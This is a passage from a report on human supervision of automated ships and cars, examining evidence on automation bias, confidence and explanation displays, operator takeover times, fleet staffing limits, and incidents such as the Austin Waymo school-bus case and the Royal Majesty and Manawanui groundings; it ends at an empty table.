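### Showing how confident the software is

A confidence score might help operators decide which advice to question. In the second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 56 psychology students played a similar game, and half saw a score beside each recommendation. This time Caskade was right in 75% of turns, so students needed to reject wrong advice three times as often as right advice.

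Students who saw the score followed 76% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice, compared with 75% and 51% for those who did not see it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The two-choice calculation gives about 67% correct decisions with the score and 68% without it, and always following the advice would again have been better.

The score may not have helped because it did not match Caskade's accuracy. In the easiest rounds, the score was between 75% and 80%, although Caskade was always right. In the hardest, it was between 65% and 69%, although Caskade was right only 59% of the time. Students who took the score at face value would have trusted the software too little in the easiest rounds and too much in the hardest.

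Students followed less advice as the rounds became harder, whether or not they saw the score. Compliance fell from 81% in the easiest rounds to 73% in the middle group and 64% in the hardest. The researchers had expected people to rely on the software more when they struggled. They think students learned from the feedback that Caskade made more mistakes in hard rounds, and that students may also have overestimated their own judgement. Some distrust was sensible, but in the hardest rounds students also rejected more of the correct advice.

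The Australian experiment with unmanned vehicles, described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, used more accurate labels. Advice marked "highly confident" was right about 90% of the time, and advice marked "somewhat confident" about 60%. When students saw the lower label, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. Overall, students with the labels made no better decisions than students without them.

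Showing the software's reasoning improved decisions in that experiment, but only because students became more inclined to agree and so accepted more of the correct advice. They rejected no more of the wrong advice, even though the fuller display made the mistakes visible. If the software had failed to account for rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the chart that explained its calculation, and a student could have spotted the gap by comparing the chart with the map.

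Confidence information can help when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. The same article cites a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which software advised pilots about ice forming on an aircraft in flight. When the software reported low confidence, its advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots who could see the software's current confidence showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

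Many of those pilots rejected all low-confidence advice. With only two choices, that would be a good strategy if the advice were right 25% of the time, but a bad one if it were right 60% of the time. Operators therefore need to know how often low-confidence advice is right, and they may not be able to tell from a colour or a word on the screen.

### Reasons that people could check

An experiment for the US Army gives the clearest evidence that explanations can help people catch errors. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked 60 people aged 18 to 32 to supervise a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated city. Software called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong, over three half-hour missions.

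Participants also searched the vehicles' camera feeds for threats and answered questions about the mission. A map showed possible hazards on the planned route, and a commander sent messages saying whether a hazard was real or had cleared. Participants had to use these messages to decide whether to accept each suggestion.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. The first saw only the suggestions, and the second also saw the reason for each one. The third saw the suggestions, the reasons and the age of the underlying information, such as one, four or six hours. The table shows each group's average results alongside the result of accepting every suggestion.

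| What participants saw | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 |
| Accepting every suggestion | 6 | 0 | 12 |

People who saw reasons for the suggestions accepted about a third as many wrong suggestions as people who didn't. They also made more correct decisions overall, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Eight people accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of them were in the group that saw no reasons.

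All three groups did better than they would have by accepting every suggestion from RoboLeader. RoboLeader was right two-thirds of the time, so to do better than that, participants had to reject wrong suggestions at more than twice the rate of right ones. People who saw reasons rejected 81% of the wrong suggestions and 9% of the right ones, a ratio of about nine. Even people who saw only the suggestions had a ratio of more than six.

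The commander's messages probably explain much of the contrast with the ship game. The messages gave participants a separate source of information, and participants could tell from the software's reason which message to compare it with. For example, if RoboLeader suggested avoiding fog just after the commander reported that it had cleared, the participant could see that the suggestion was out of date. The simulation also paused while participants decided, which gave them time to check. The students in the ship game had eight seconds and could check the advice only against their own judgement of the ships' movements.

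Adding the age of the information undid much of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think the age made the suggestions more ambiguous and so encouraged complacency, which in this experiment meant accepting suggestions that participants should have rejected. Someone who knows a warning is four hours old still doesn't know whether the hazard is there. A more useful display might show whether anyone has confirmed the hazard since the warning.

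The people who saw only the reasons made the best decisions, but they rated the software less usable than either of the other groups did and trusted it less than those who also saw the age of the information. Trust was a weak guide to behaviour in the ship game too, where differences in trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation in compliance in the first experiment. A company that chooses the display operators trust most may therefore choose one that helps them catch fewer errors.

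In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also showed participants the hazards on the alternative route. Access to the software's reasons then had little effect on how many wrong suggestions they accepted, and differences between individuals mattered more. People who can compare both routes themselves may have less need to know why the software prefers one, so better information about the surroundings may sometimes replace an explanation.

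### What navigators do with advice

None of these experiments used navigators. Officers with years at sea might spot bad advice that a student would miss, or they might be too ready to reject good advice that differs from their habits. The studies that did involve navigators mostly recorded their opinions, so they are better evidence of how navigators judge advice than of whether it improves their decisions.

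In a simulator study at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, 19 participants tried a collision-avoidance aid made by Wärtsilä, a marine equipment company. Seven were final-year students, and most of the others were officers, pilots or instructors. They sailed through three-ship encounters, sometimes with the aid and sometimes without. The software suggested changes of course or speed on the assumption that the other ships would keep theirs. It could also play a manoeuvre forward on the chart to show how the encounter would develop.

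The participants valued this preview most. They also liked suggestions that matched their own plans, and one compared the software to having a "buddy" on the bridge. But if a suggestion conflicted with their plan early in an encounter, they strongly criticised the software and soon disregarded it. They seemed more tolerant of later conflicts if the early suggestions had matched their plans.

A navigator who follows software's advice only when it agrees with their own plan will make the same decisions as they would without it. They may feel more confident, but the software can't correct their mistakes. Early agreement also isn't a good reason to accept later advice, since the software may be right about a simple crossing and wrong when another ship turns unexpectedly.

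The participants had good reasons to be cautious. They agreed that the software lacked seamanship, which for them included considering how their own manoeuvre would affect other ships. It calculated what was best for one ship and did not account for conflicts between the others. Some worried that navigators would take shortcuts and lose skills. The simulator had good visibility and no wind or current. The researchers did not measure whether the participants made better decisions with the software.

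In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) used a survey to examine more directly whether advice changed people's minds. They recruited through the Antwerp Maritime Academy in Belgium and received 66 completed responses, about half from captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at still images of ships on a collision course and described what they would do. They then saw an assistant's decision, with scores showing how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

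Respondents rarely changed their plans. The typical answer to the statement "After seeing the assistant, I changed what I intended to do" was 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreement was slightly higher in a crowded scenario with several other vessels and a buoy.

The assistant was always right, and most respondents had already assessed the situation correctly, so they had little reason to change their minds. The survey therefore doesn't show that navigators ignore good advice, and it can't show whether they would have caught a wrong recommendation. Some respondents feared that others would miss such errors, and that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves and never learn to judge traffic.

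In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) did include poor advice, and their test was closer to the work of a remote operations centre. They told seven final-year deck-officer students that they were supervising eight ships from shore. When a ship needed attention, the student went to a simulated bridge and had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre. A chart showed a suggested route but gave no reasons for it.

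An experienced navigator had secretly planned the eight routes and made four of them worse than they could have been, though none would have caused a collision. Afterwards, the students on average rated the system's accuracy at 60 out of 100 and their comfort with relying on it for critical decisions at 44.

The students' comments show how easily someone can misread a correctly displayed route. In one encounter, two ships approached from starboard. The suggested route passed behind the first and then turned to port to leave more room for the second, but students thought it would take their ship ahead of both. Five of the seven said that suggestions were much harder to understand when the system had to allow for more than one ship.

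All seven wanted to fast-forward the encounter to see how it would end, similar to the preview that the Swedish participants valued. A preview would have shown them at once that the route went behind the first ship. It lets the operator check the result of a manoeuvre without following the software's reasoning. But it relies on predictions, and could falsely reassure the operator if the other ship changes course. Madsen and colleagues did not report how often the students followed the poor suggestions, so it is unclear whether a preview would have led to better decisions.

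### The wrong answer in Austin

Operators can fail by overriding good decisions from software as well as by accepting bad advice from it. In the Austin school-bus case, the software had made the right decision and the remote agent's "No" reversed it. The NTSB account shows that conditions were good, with clear daylight and a dry road just before 8 a.m. The Waymo car was approaching the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

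Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. After the Waymo car requested help, another car overtook it on the right and passed the bus before the agent replied. When the Waymo car drove on, the vehicle behind it followed.

The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published this account in March 2026. The agent may have misread the images, or seen other cars passing and assumed the bus was not loading. Whatever the cause, the agent's answer was worse than no answer, because the car was already waiting as the law required.

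The agent put children at risk by wrongly answering "No", whereas a wrong "Yes" would have made the car wait only a little longer than necessary.

The benefit of the service depends heavily on the agents' error rate. Suppose that half the buses that cars ask about have active signals, and that agents always recognise the ones that don't. If agents wrongly answer "No" for one in every 1,000 buses with active signals, the service saves 1,000 cars an unnecessary wait for each car it sends past a loading bus. If they are wrong for one in 50, it saves only 50. A regulator would need to know the error rate for this question, because an average across all requests could obscure it by including thousands of easy questions about traffic cones.

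Waymo's software also made mistakes. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses that school year before the company issued a recall in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a query into whether the recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the query covers 2,895 vehicles.

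Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after that date, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The Austin incident happened eight weeks after the update. To prevent it, the software would have had to keep the car waiting after the agent gave the wrong answer. Better detection of school buses would not have been enough, because the car had already stopped.

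## Can an operator who has been watching step in soon enough?

The Waymo car in Austin had already stopped when it sent a request for help, so its remote agent did not have to respond quickly. An operator whose craft is moving towards a hazard has to take control before the craft reaches it. In simulated ferry crossings, most operators did this, but some collisions happened before the operator had taken control. The slowest captains and drivers need several times as long as the average. Extra time does not always help, because a crew can misunderstand what the automation is doing, as happened in two ship accidents.

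A human can take control when the system asks them to (a *handover*) or when they notice the need themselves (a *takeover*). *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) found that people's unsafe control actions cluster in handovers and emergencies.

### The steps of an intervention

If a ship's software fails to give way to another ship, the supervisor ashore has to notice the problem or hear an alarm, look at the right screen, work out what is happening, decide on a manoeuvre and take control. The ship then has to respond. Distance slows most of these steps.

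Problems are harder to notice from shore because remote operators can't feel the ship heel or hear the engine change. Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that they lack the physical cues they would have on board and depend more on technology. In a trial described in *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six people monitoring simulated uncrewed cargo ships from shore ran into perceptual limits, even though the system consisted of components that designers assume to be reliable.

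An operator supervising several vessels takes longer to see what is happening, because they have to find the right vessel and bring up its cameras. If they have not been following the encounter, they also need longer to understand it. A display with more information can help them understand, but it takes longer to read.

Remote operators see where the craft was a moment ago, and their commands then take time to travel back. If the delay were 250 milliseconds each way, the median Waymo gives for its overseas centres, a car at 35 miles per hour would travel nearly eight metres during the half-second round trip. A ferry at 3 knots (5.6 km/h) would move less than one metre. For most ships, the time a supervisor needs to understand the situation therefore matters far more than the delay on the link.

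Ships respond more slowly than cars when an operator steps in. A car at 35 miles per hour can brake to a stop in two or three seconds on a dry road, while a large cargo ship may need several minutes. A ship's supervisor can therefore make the right decision but too late for the ship to stop in time.

### Twenty or sixty seconds to avoid a collision

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of these steps for ships. In it, 32 gamers and navigators monitored simulated vessels from a control room. Each dealt first with a handover and then with a takeover. The researchers varied five factors, each with two conditions.

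| Factor | Conditions | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamer or navigator | Neither group did better |
| Time spent watching beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor, although it affected boredom |
| Vessels to supervise | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
| Decision support | Present or absent | Worse when absent |

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) used data from the larger experiment to study collisions. The simulated ferry was a copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre research vessel that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built to carry passengers across a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. In the simulation, the ferry travelled back and forth at 3 knots while small boats passed along the canal at about 5 knots.

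When one boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. This put the ferry in the path of a second boat, and the software could not handle two boats at once. The operator had to press a button to switch to manual control and then steer clear with a joystick. The second boat was travelling at 5 knots, so it was about 50 metres from the point of collision when the operator had 20 seconds to act, and about 150 metres away when the operator had 60.

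The boats collided before the operator took control in ten sessions and afterwards in three more. If the analysis covers all 64 interventions by the 32 participants, about one in five ended in a collision, and most of those collisions happened because the operator was too late rather than steered badly.

Cheng and colleagues then used the results to build a statistical model of how each factor affected the chance of an error. The time available had the largest effect on taking over, followed by the complexity of the task and whether the system gave a warning. In the complex version, the estimated chance of failing to take control in time was 31%, and the estimated chance of failing in the manoeuvre that followed was 15%.

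The 31% can't be attributed to the number of ferries alone, because operators with three ferries also had to watch 15 other boats, while operators with one ferry had fewer than ten. The operators with three ferries may have been late because they had to switch between ferries, because the canal was crowded, or both.

The experiment was also easier than a real shift in some ways. The researchers made sure participants could see and hear any request to take over, and required them to keep watching the screens. The results therefore don't cover operators who have left the desk, turned to another task or missed the alarm. Participants also had some practice before they had to spot a danger without a prompt, because the handover always came first.

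The standard for an adequate takeover was also low. Cheng and colleagues required only that both boats still be more than 15.4 metres away, the combined length of the ferry and a boat. A boat at 5 knots covers that distance in six seconds, so an operator could meet the standard and still have almost no time to choose a manoeuvre.

The gamers' performance suggests that people can learn to steer a small simulated ferry without a seafaring career. It is weaker evidence about larger ships, where an operator has to apply the collision regulations, speak to other bridge crews by radio and judge how a heavy vessel will respond.

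### Boredom after half an hour

Cheng and colleagues chose their two watching times because earlier studies suggested that people stay alert for about five minutes and probably lose vigilance after 20 to 30. The longer condition therefore ended at about the point where vigilance should start to fail. Their finding that longer watching barely affected performance does not necessarily contradict the half-hour limit in the vigilance research that Bainbridge relied on.

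Participants also knew they were in an experiment, and all of them faced an incident within half an hour. A supervisor on a quiet route might go weeks without an emergency. The result is reassuring about the first half-hour of a watch but provides little evidence about the tenth hour of a 12-hour shift.

Even in the short test, boredom may have mattered when time was short. Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect from boredom alone, but they did find one from boredom combined with the time available. An operator whose attention has drifted might need a few extra seconds to recover, a delay that makes little difference with 60 seconds to act but could cause a collision when there are only 20. Safety operators in test cars have even less time, as in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where the operator of an Uber test car had been looking away from the road.

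### Captains called to the bridge

Some designs for autonomous ships would keep a small crew on board who could rest until the automation alerted them. Captains already work in a similar way. A junior officer runs the ship for hours and calls the captain when something goes wrong. The captain then has to reach the bridge, find out what is happening and often take over.

Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 qualified captains how long they would need to take over control of a ship (*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*). Their average estimate was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 and 30 minutes, respectively. Nine of the 47 said they would need five minutes in an emergency. In that time, a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 km). More experienced captains did not give shorter estimates.

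The captains also recalled their most stressful call. On average, they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 before it would have been too late. Of the 37 who rated the exchange with the junior officer, 27 said it was effective. Only 18 called the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment effective, and 11 called them ineffective.

This comparison is a problem for any ship that runs without an officer on watch. A junior officer can tell the captain that a fishing boat has turned unexpectedly and is not answering the radio, while an alarm may indicate only that the closest point of approach is too small. Without that officer, whoever takes control must rely at least at first on information from the automation.

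The survey also shows how hard it is to list in advance the situations that might need a human. None of the captains named fire when asked why they were usually called to the bridge, but fire came up when they described their most stressful calls.

These times are estimates from memory, and the sample is small. They also include getting to the bridge, which may account for much of the three minutes. An operator already at a console in a remote operations centre would save that time, so the figures are most useful for ships whose crew rest on board.

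### Drivers have seconds

Drivers face the same steps on a much shorter timescale. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) cites a typical range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for taking control when there is no immediate danger. The time depends partly on what else the driver is doing. A car at 95 km/h travels about 50 metres in 1.9 seconds and nearly 680 metres in 25.7 seconds.

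Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot gave drivers ten seconds' warning, which is well within that range. Drivers might respond faster if they knew they were in danger, but Levendovics and colleagues warn that an emergency can also slow their response because they have more to take in at once.

Their own experiment shows how much a driver may have to do in an emergency. Fifteen licensed drivers used the console of a surgical robot, which the researchers had fitted with a steering wheel and pedals. The drivers typed a message on a phone while a simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds. An alarm then sounded three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian.

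The pedestrian had stepped in front of the car in half of the scenarios and was walking safely on the pavement in the other half. The drivers knew they would be penalised for braking unnecessarily, so they had to put their heads back into the viewer, find the pedestrian and judge the danger before acting. In some scenarios, an oncoming car also made swerving risky.

The console resembles a remote driver's workstation more than a car, because the driver sees the road only through the viewer. A remote driver who took over a moving car would also have to cope with video delay, and might not have been watching that car. Tesla's low speed limits for remote driving largely avoid this problem.

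### Why the average is a poor safety limit

An operator is late if the time they need, *T*, is longer than the time they have, *B*. What matters for safety is how often this happens:

P(late) = P(*T* > *B*)

Comparing the two averages does not give this probability, because both times vary. In the captains' most stressful calls, the average time available exceeds the average time needed by five minutes. But the longest time any captain gave for an emergency was ten minutes, which is more than the average time available, and some emergencies leave much less time than the average.

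A good average can also include a few very slow responses. Suppose that 19 out of 20 captains need 2.5 minutes and the other needs ten. The average is 2.9 minutes, the same as in the survey. A designer who doubled it to be safe would allow 5.8 minutes, and one captain in 20 would still be late. A fleet whose ships called for help 1,000 times a year would get 50 late responses.

Operators may also respond slowly when they have the least time to spare. Heavy traffic gives them more to understand and can shorten the time before a collision. Designers also can't count on people responding faster when a situation is urgent. The captains had 8.1 minutes in their most stressful call and 10.3 in their most recent one, but they took almost the same time to respond to both. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains go to the bridge as fast as they can for any call and learn how urgent it is only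 when they get there.

Small experiments can't show how common the slowest responses are. If the true chance of a late response is *p*, the chance that all of *n* operators respond in time is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 32 operators and a *p* of 9%, that chance is about 5%. So even if everyone in a 32-person experiment had taken over in time, the true rate of late responses could plausibly be as high as 9%. To show with the same confidence that it was below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 trials with no late responses.

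A designer should therefore time the warning for a slow operator, such as the slowest in 100, and decide what the craft will do if nobody responds in time. Stopping is the usual choice, but it has to be safe where the craft is. In the Trondheim simulation, the ferry was in danger because it had stopped in the path of the second boat.

### Royal Majesty: 33 hours without noticing

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. It ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, the following night with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

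The cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose 52 minutes after departure, according to the NTSB. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. It could no longer measure how far wind and current were pushing the ship off course. The error grew by an average of only half a nautical mile an hour, but it kept growing for more than 33 hours.

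Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, explain why the crew missed the change. The receiver's alarm lasted less than a second and sounded like a digital watch. It went off during the busy first hour of the voyage, around the time the harbour pilot was leaving. After that, the only sign on the receiver was the codes "DR" and "SOL", in characters about a sixth the size of the position figures. The screen measured 7.5 by 9 centimetres and stood behind a curtain at the back of the bridge.

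Officers looked at this screen for latitude and longitude whenever they marked the ship's position on the chart. Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish available information from information that people could realistically notice while doing their job. The codes were available throughout the voyage, but an officer would have had to know what they meant, expect that they might appear and realise what they implied for the autopilot.

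The system's backup check failed for the same reason as the main system. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and compared it with the receiver's position. According to the NTSB, a loud alarm would sound if the two were more than 200 metres apart. But the receiver was now using dead reckoning too, and it labelled its estimates as valid satellite positions. The autopilot regularly updated its own calculation from these estimates, so the two positions always agreed.

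There were still signs that the ship was off course, but the officers interpreted them to fit the position on the screen. On the evening of the grounding, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but glare from the setting sun prevented him from confirming what it was. When the captain asked about the buoy, the chief officer said the ship had passed it and that he had detected it on radar. He did not mention that he hadn't seen it. Later, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing, and nobody told the captain.

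The NTSB blamed overreliance on the automation, the second officer's failure to act on these signs, poor training by the cruise line and the design of the bridge system. None of the officers had worked with an integrated bridge system before, and the cruise line had not bought the manufacturer's training course. The officers had more than a day to correct the course, far longer than participants had in any of the experiments, but they never realised they needed to act.

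### HMNZS Manawanui: the wrong explanation

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui was surveying the seabed near a reef off Samoa when it ran aground. It sank the next day, after all 75 people on board had escaped. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* used the ship's voyage recorder to reconstruct what happened on the bridge.

The ship was heading towards the reef at about 6 knots and was due to turn to starboard. The officer of the watch had made the previous turn by hand, but the recorder indicates that the ship was back in autopilot by about 18:13:08. At 18:14:47, he ordered the next turn, but the thrusters, which both propel and steer the ship, did not respond and kept it on the autopilot's course.

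The crew noticed the problem quickly. At 18:15:57, the officer told his supervisor that the ship would not steer to starboard, and 46 seconds later he ordered the thrusters to push astern. The thrusters kept pushing ahead, and the ship sped up as he increased the power. It was moving at about 10.7 knots when it hit the reef at 18:17:59, just over three minutes after the order to turn.

The supervisor had called the captain at 18:16:55, and she reached the bridge in 25 seconds. That is much faster than the three minutes captains gave in the survey, but it left her only 39 seconds to work out what was wrong. The officer correctly told her that he had ordered full power astern and the ship was not stopping, but this did not reveal that the autopilot was on.

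The crew had blamed a thruster fault, according to the head of the navy in RNZ's *Manawanui sinking report released* (2024). That fitted what they could see, because the thrusters were not pointing where the officer had ordered, as could also happen if they had failed. The crew could not have worked out whether the cause was a thruster fault or the autopilot by watching the thruster angles for longer, but they could have by checking the autopilot.

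The crew wrongly diagnosed a thruster failure. The court found no evidence of a steering or control failure. The navy's procedure for a thruster failure could still have saved the ship, because its first step was to take the ship out of autopilot. Nobody did so until 18:27:40, almost ten minutes after the ship first hit the reef. The officer at the controls held the navy's certification for this ship, but his supervisor and the captain did not.

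Manawanui had a full crew, and its autopilot was much simpler than the software on an autonomous ship. A supervisor ashore could still make the same mistake by sending steering commands to a ship that is still under automatic control. The mistake would be harder to recognise over a video link, because the ship would also seem unresponsive if a command were delayed or lost. The screen would need to show whether the command had arrived and whether the human or the automation was steering.

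## How many vessels or vehicles can one person oversee?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 43 cars for every remote agent on duty. Veitch and colleagues found that operators in the Trondheim ferry simulation did worse with three small ferries than with one. A ferry supervisor has to watch every craft all the time, so attention limits how many one person can oversee. Waymo's agents see a car only after it sends a request for help, and the limit is how fast the pool of agents can answer.

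### Watching several ships at once

In *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships*, Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues (2023) ran two simulator exercises with gamers and navigators. Workload was higher when participants supervised three ships rather than one. Samples in this field are small. For example, *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation* (Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues, 2023), a study from the same Norwegian project, included eight trained navigators and no other participants.

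In one study, eight people watched a 12-minute recording of three uncrewed cargo ships crossing the Oslo fjord and said aloud what they would do. They had maps and a video feed from each ship. When one ship came onto a collision course with a leisure boat, five of the six people with usable eye-tracking data looked mainly at the area around those two vessels. This was sensible, but it left less attention for the other ships, one of which hit a dock at 10 knots about a minute after the encounter. The researchers call for more work on tunnel vision among people who supervise several ships.

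Arholm's master's thesis at Leiden University, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (2019), compared overseeing one, three and six ships in a simulator at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. The 13 participants included students, current and former mariners, and staff who monitor port traffic. Each completed four half-hour sessions, three of which contained an incident, such as a rudder failure.

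| Ships watched | Participants | Workload rating | Awareness rating (higher is worse) | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 2.58 | 2.55 | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 5 | 2.66 | 2.61 | 52 seconds |

People watching six ships reported a significantly higher workload and lower awareness than people watching one. The ratings for three and six ships were almost the same, but groups of four and five people are too small to show that six ships are no harder than three. The differences in reaction time were not statistically significant.

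In the incident that needed the fastest response, the average passing distance was about 200 metres when participants oversaw one ship, 55 metres when they oversaw three and 40 metres when they oversaw six. But in the other two incidents, the three-ship group kept the greatest distance. Overall, the number of ships had no significant effect on passing distance.

Every participant with more than one ship focused too much on a single ship at some point, and ships that nobody was watching ran aground or collided. Some participants also took control of the wrong ship, because selecting a ship switched the radar to it but not the control window. This problem, which Arholm calls "ship confusion", caused at least one grounding.

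Twice, in the session with no planned incident, a participant overseeing six ships slowed one manually, turned to the others and came back to find it aground. Each time, the participant had left the ship out of autopilot, whereas the crew of Manawanui didn't realise that their ship was in autopilot.

Better software could synchronise the screens, show clearly which ships are under manual control, and save operators some unnecessary work. In a head-on encounter, only two participants waited long enough for their ship to avoid the other by itself. The rest took over early, and participants complained that they could not tell whether the ship had detected the other vessel or what it would do next. Displaying the planned manoeuvre might let one person watch more ships, but Arholm did not test such a display.

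Overseeing fewer ships is not always better, as participants with only one ship tapped their fingers, whistled and took phone calls. When Arholm asked how many ships one person could safely handle, the answers ranged from two to more than ten. The most common answer was four, but only three people gave it.

Splitting attention between automated systems can be tiring even when the amount of work stays the same. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave 12 undergraduates the same number of tasks to do with one system at a time or with two at once. One system recommended unmanned vehicles for a mission, and the other kept a vessel on its path. Average workload scores rose from 40 with one system to 48 with two, and awareness scores fell from 25 to 17.

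Awareness fell further when the two systems were of different types. This matters for remote operations centres like the one Man and Persson visited, where the systems all worked differently. In a second experiment with 22 students, Xu and colleagues found that showing the systems' reasoning reduced workload and raised accuracy from about 75% to 82%. As in the Australian experiments, the fuller displays did part of the students' task for them.

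### Where the figure of six ships comes from

Papers on remote operations often mention six ships per operator. The figure comes from MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships that ended in 2015. According to Arholm, MUNIN proposed that an operator spend five minutes actively monitoring each ship and then 30 minutes passively monitoring all six. MUNIN's report did not explain how the project tested this plan, and it marked the results as inconclusive.

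Under that schedule, 55 minutes pass between one close look at a ship and the next. The operators in the Trondheim simulation had 20 or 60 seconds to prevent a collision. A supervisor with six ships would therefore have to rely on an alarm or happen to notice the problem during passive monitoring.

In *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations*, Kari, Gausdal and Steinert repeat the expectation that one operator will oversee up to six ships. They measured operators' brain activity in a simulator and found that stress changed significantly when operators became responsible for more ships. They had only three participants, so the result can't support any particular limit on the number of ships.

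Vessel traffic services staff monitor larger ships in busy waters from shore, but as Høstmark and colleagues point out, each ship's master remains responsible for navigating it safely. A supervisor of uncrewed ships would take on much of the master's job for every ship on the screen, so vessel traffic services don't show that one person can handle far more ships.

### How long each craft can be left alone

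Robotics researchers use a measure called *fan-out* to estimate how many robots one person can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the person spends on the robot each time they attend to it. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can oversee at once, is *NT*/*IT* + 1. If a ship can be left alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is ten. If it needs three minutes, the fan-out is four.

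Fan-out is also the inverse of the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, according to *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020). In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. The robot that could plan would therefore take up about 43% of the operator's time and the other about 60%, so one person could not manage three of either kind.

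Other tasks allow one person to oversee more vehicles. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier experiments in which people sent simulated robots to search an area. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, and the researchers expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

The formula assumes that the robots are alike and uses average times. It also leaves out the time a person needs to catch up on what has happened since they last looked, unless that time is counted as interaction. If a supervisor needs an extra minute to catch up on each ship, the interaction in the first example takes two minutes instead of one, and the fan-out drops from 10 to 5.5.

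A more serious problem is that several ships may need attention at the same moment. Suppose that each of *n* ships needs attention 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two need it at once is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ − *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

A supervisor would face competing demands about 3% of the time with three ships, 11% with six and 26% with ten, even though the formula gives a fan-out of ten for these ships. Demands would overlap more often in a storm or a crowded strait, where the same conditions affect several ships at once.

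Fan-out is therefore best treated as an upper limit. It is most useful for machines that can wait safely, such as a small robot that stops on a wide pavement.

### Answering requests from a fleet

Remote assistance avoids the strain of constant watching, but requests can arrive faster than workers can answer them. In a hypothetical example, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles sends 600 requests an hour, each request takes one minute on average, and 15 workers answer them from a shared queue.

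The requests add up to ten hours of work every hour, so the workers are busy two-thirds of the time. Some requests still have to wait because they arrive in clusters. Call centres estimate the share that waits with a formula known as Erlang C. With *A* hours of work arriving per hour and *c* workers, it is:

P(wait) = *X* / (*S* + *X*), where *X* = (*A*ᶜ / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *A*)

*S* is the sum of *A*ᵏ / *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that the time each takes varies randomly around the average. With *A* = 10 and *c* = 15, about one request in ten waits, for an average of 12 seconds. The table compares this with two other ways to staff the same fleet.

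| Staffing | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
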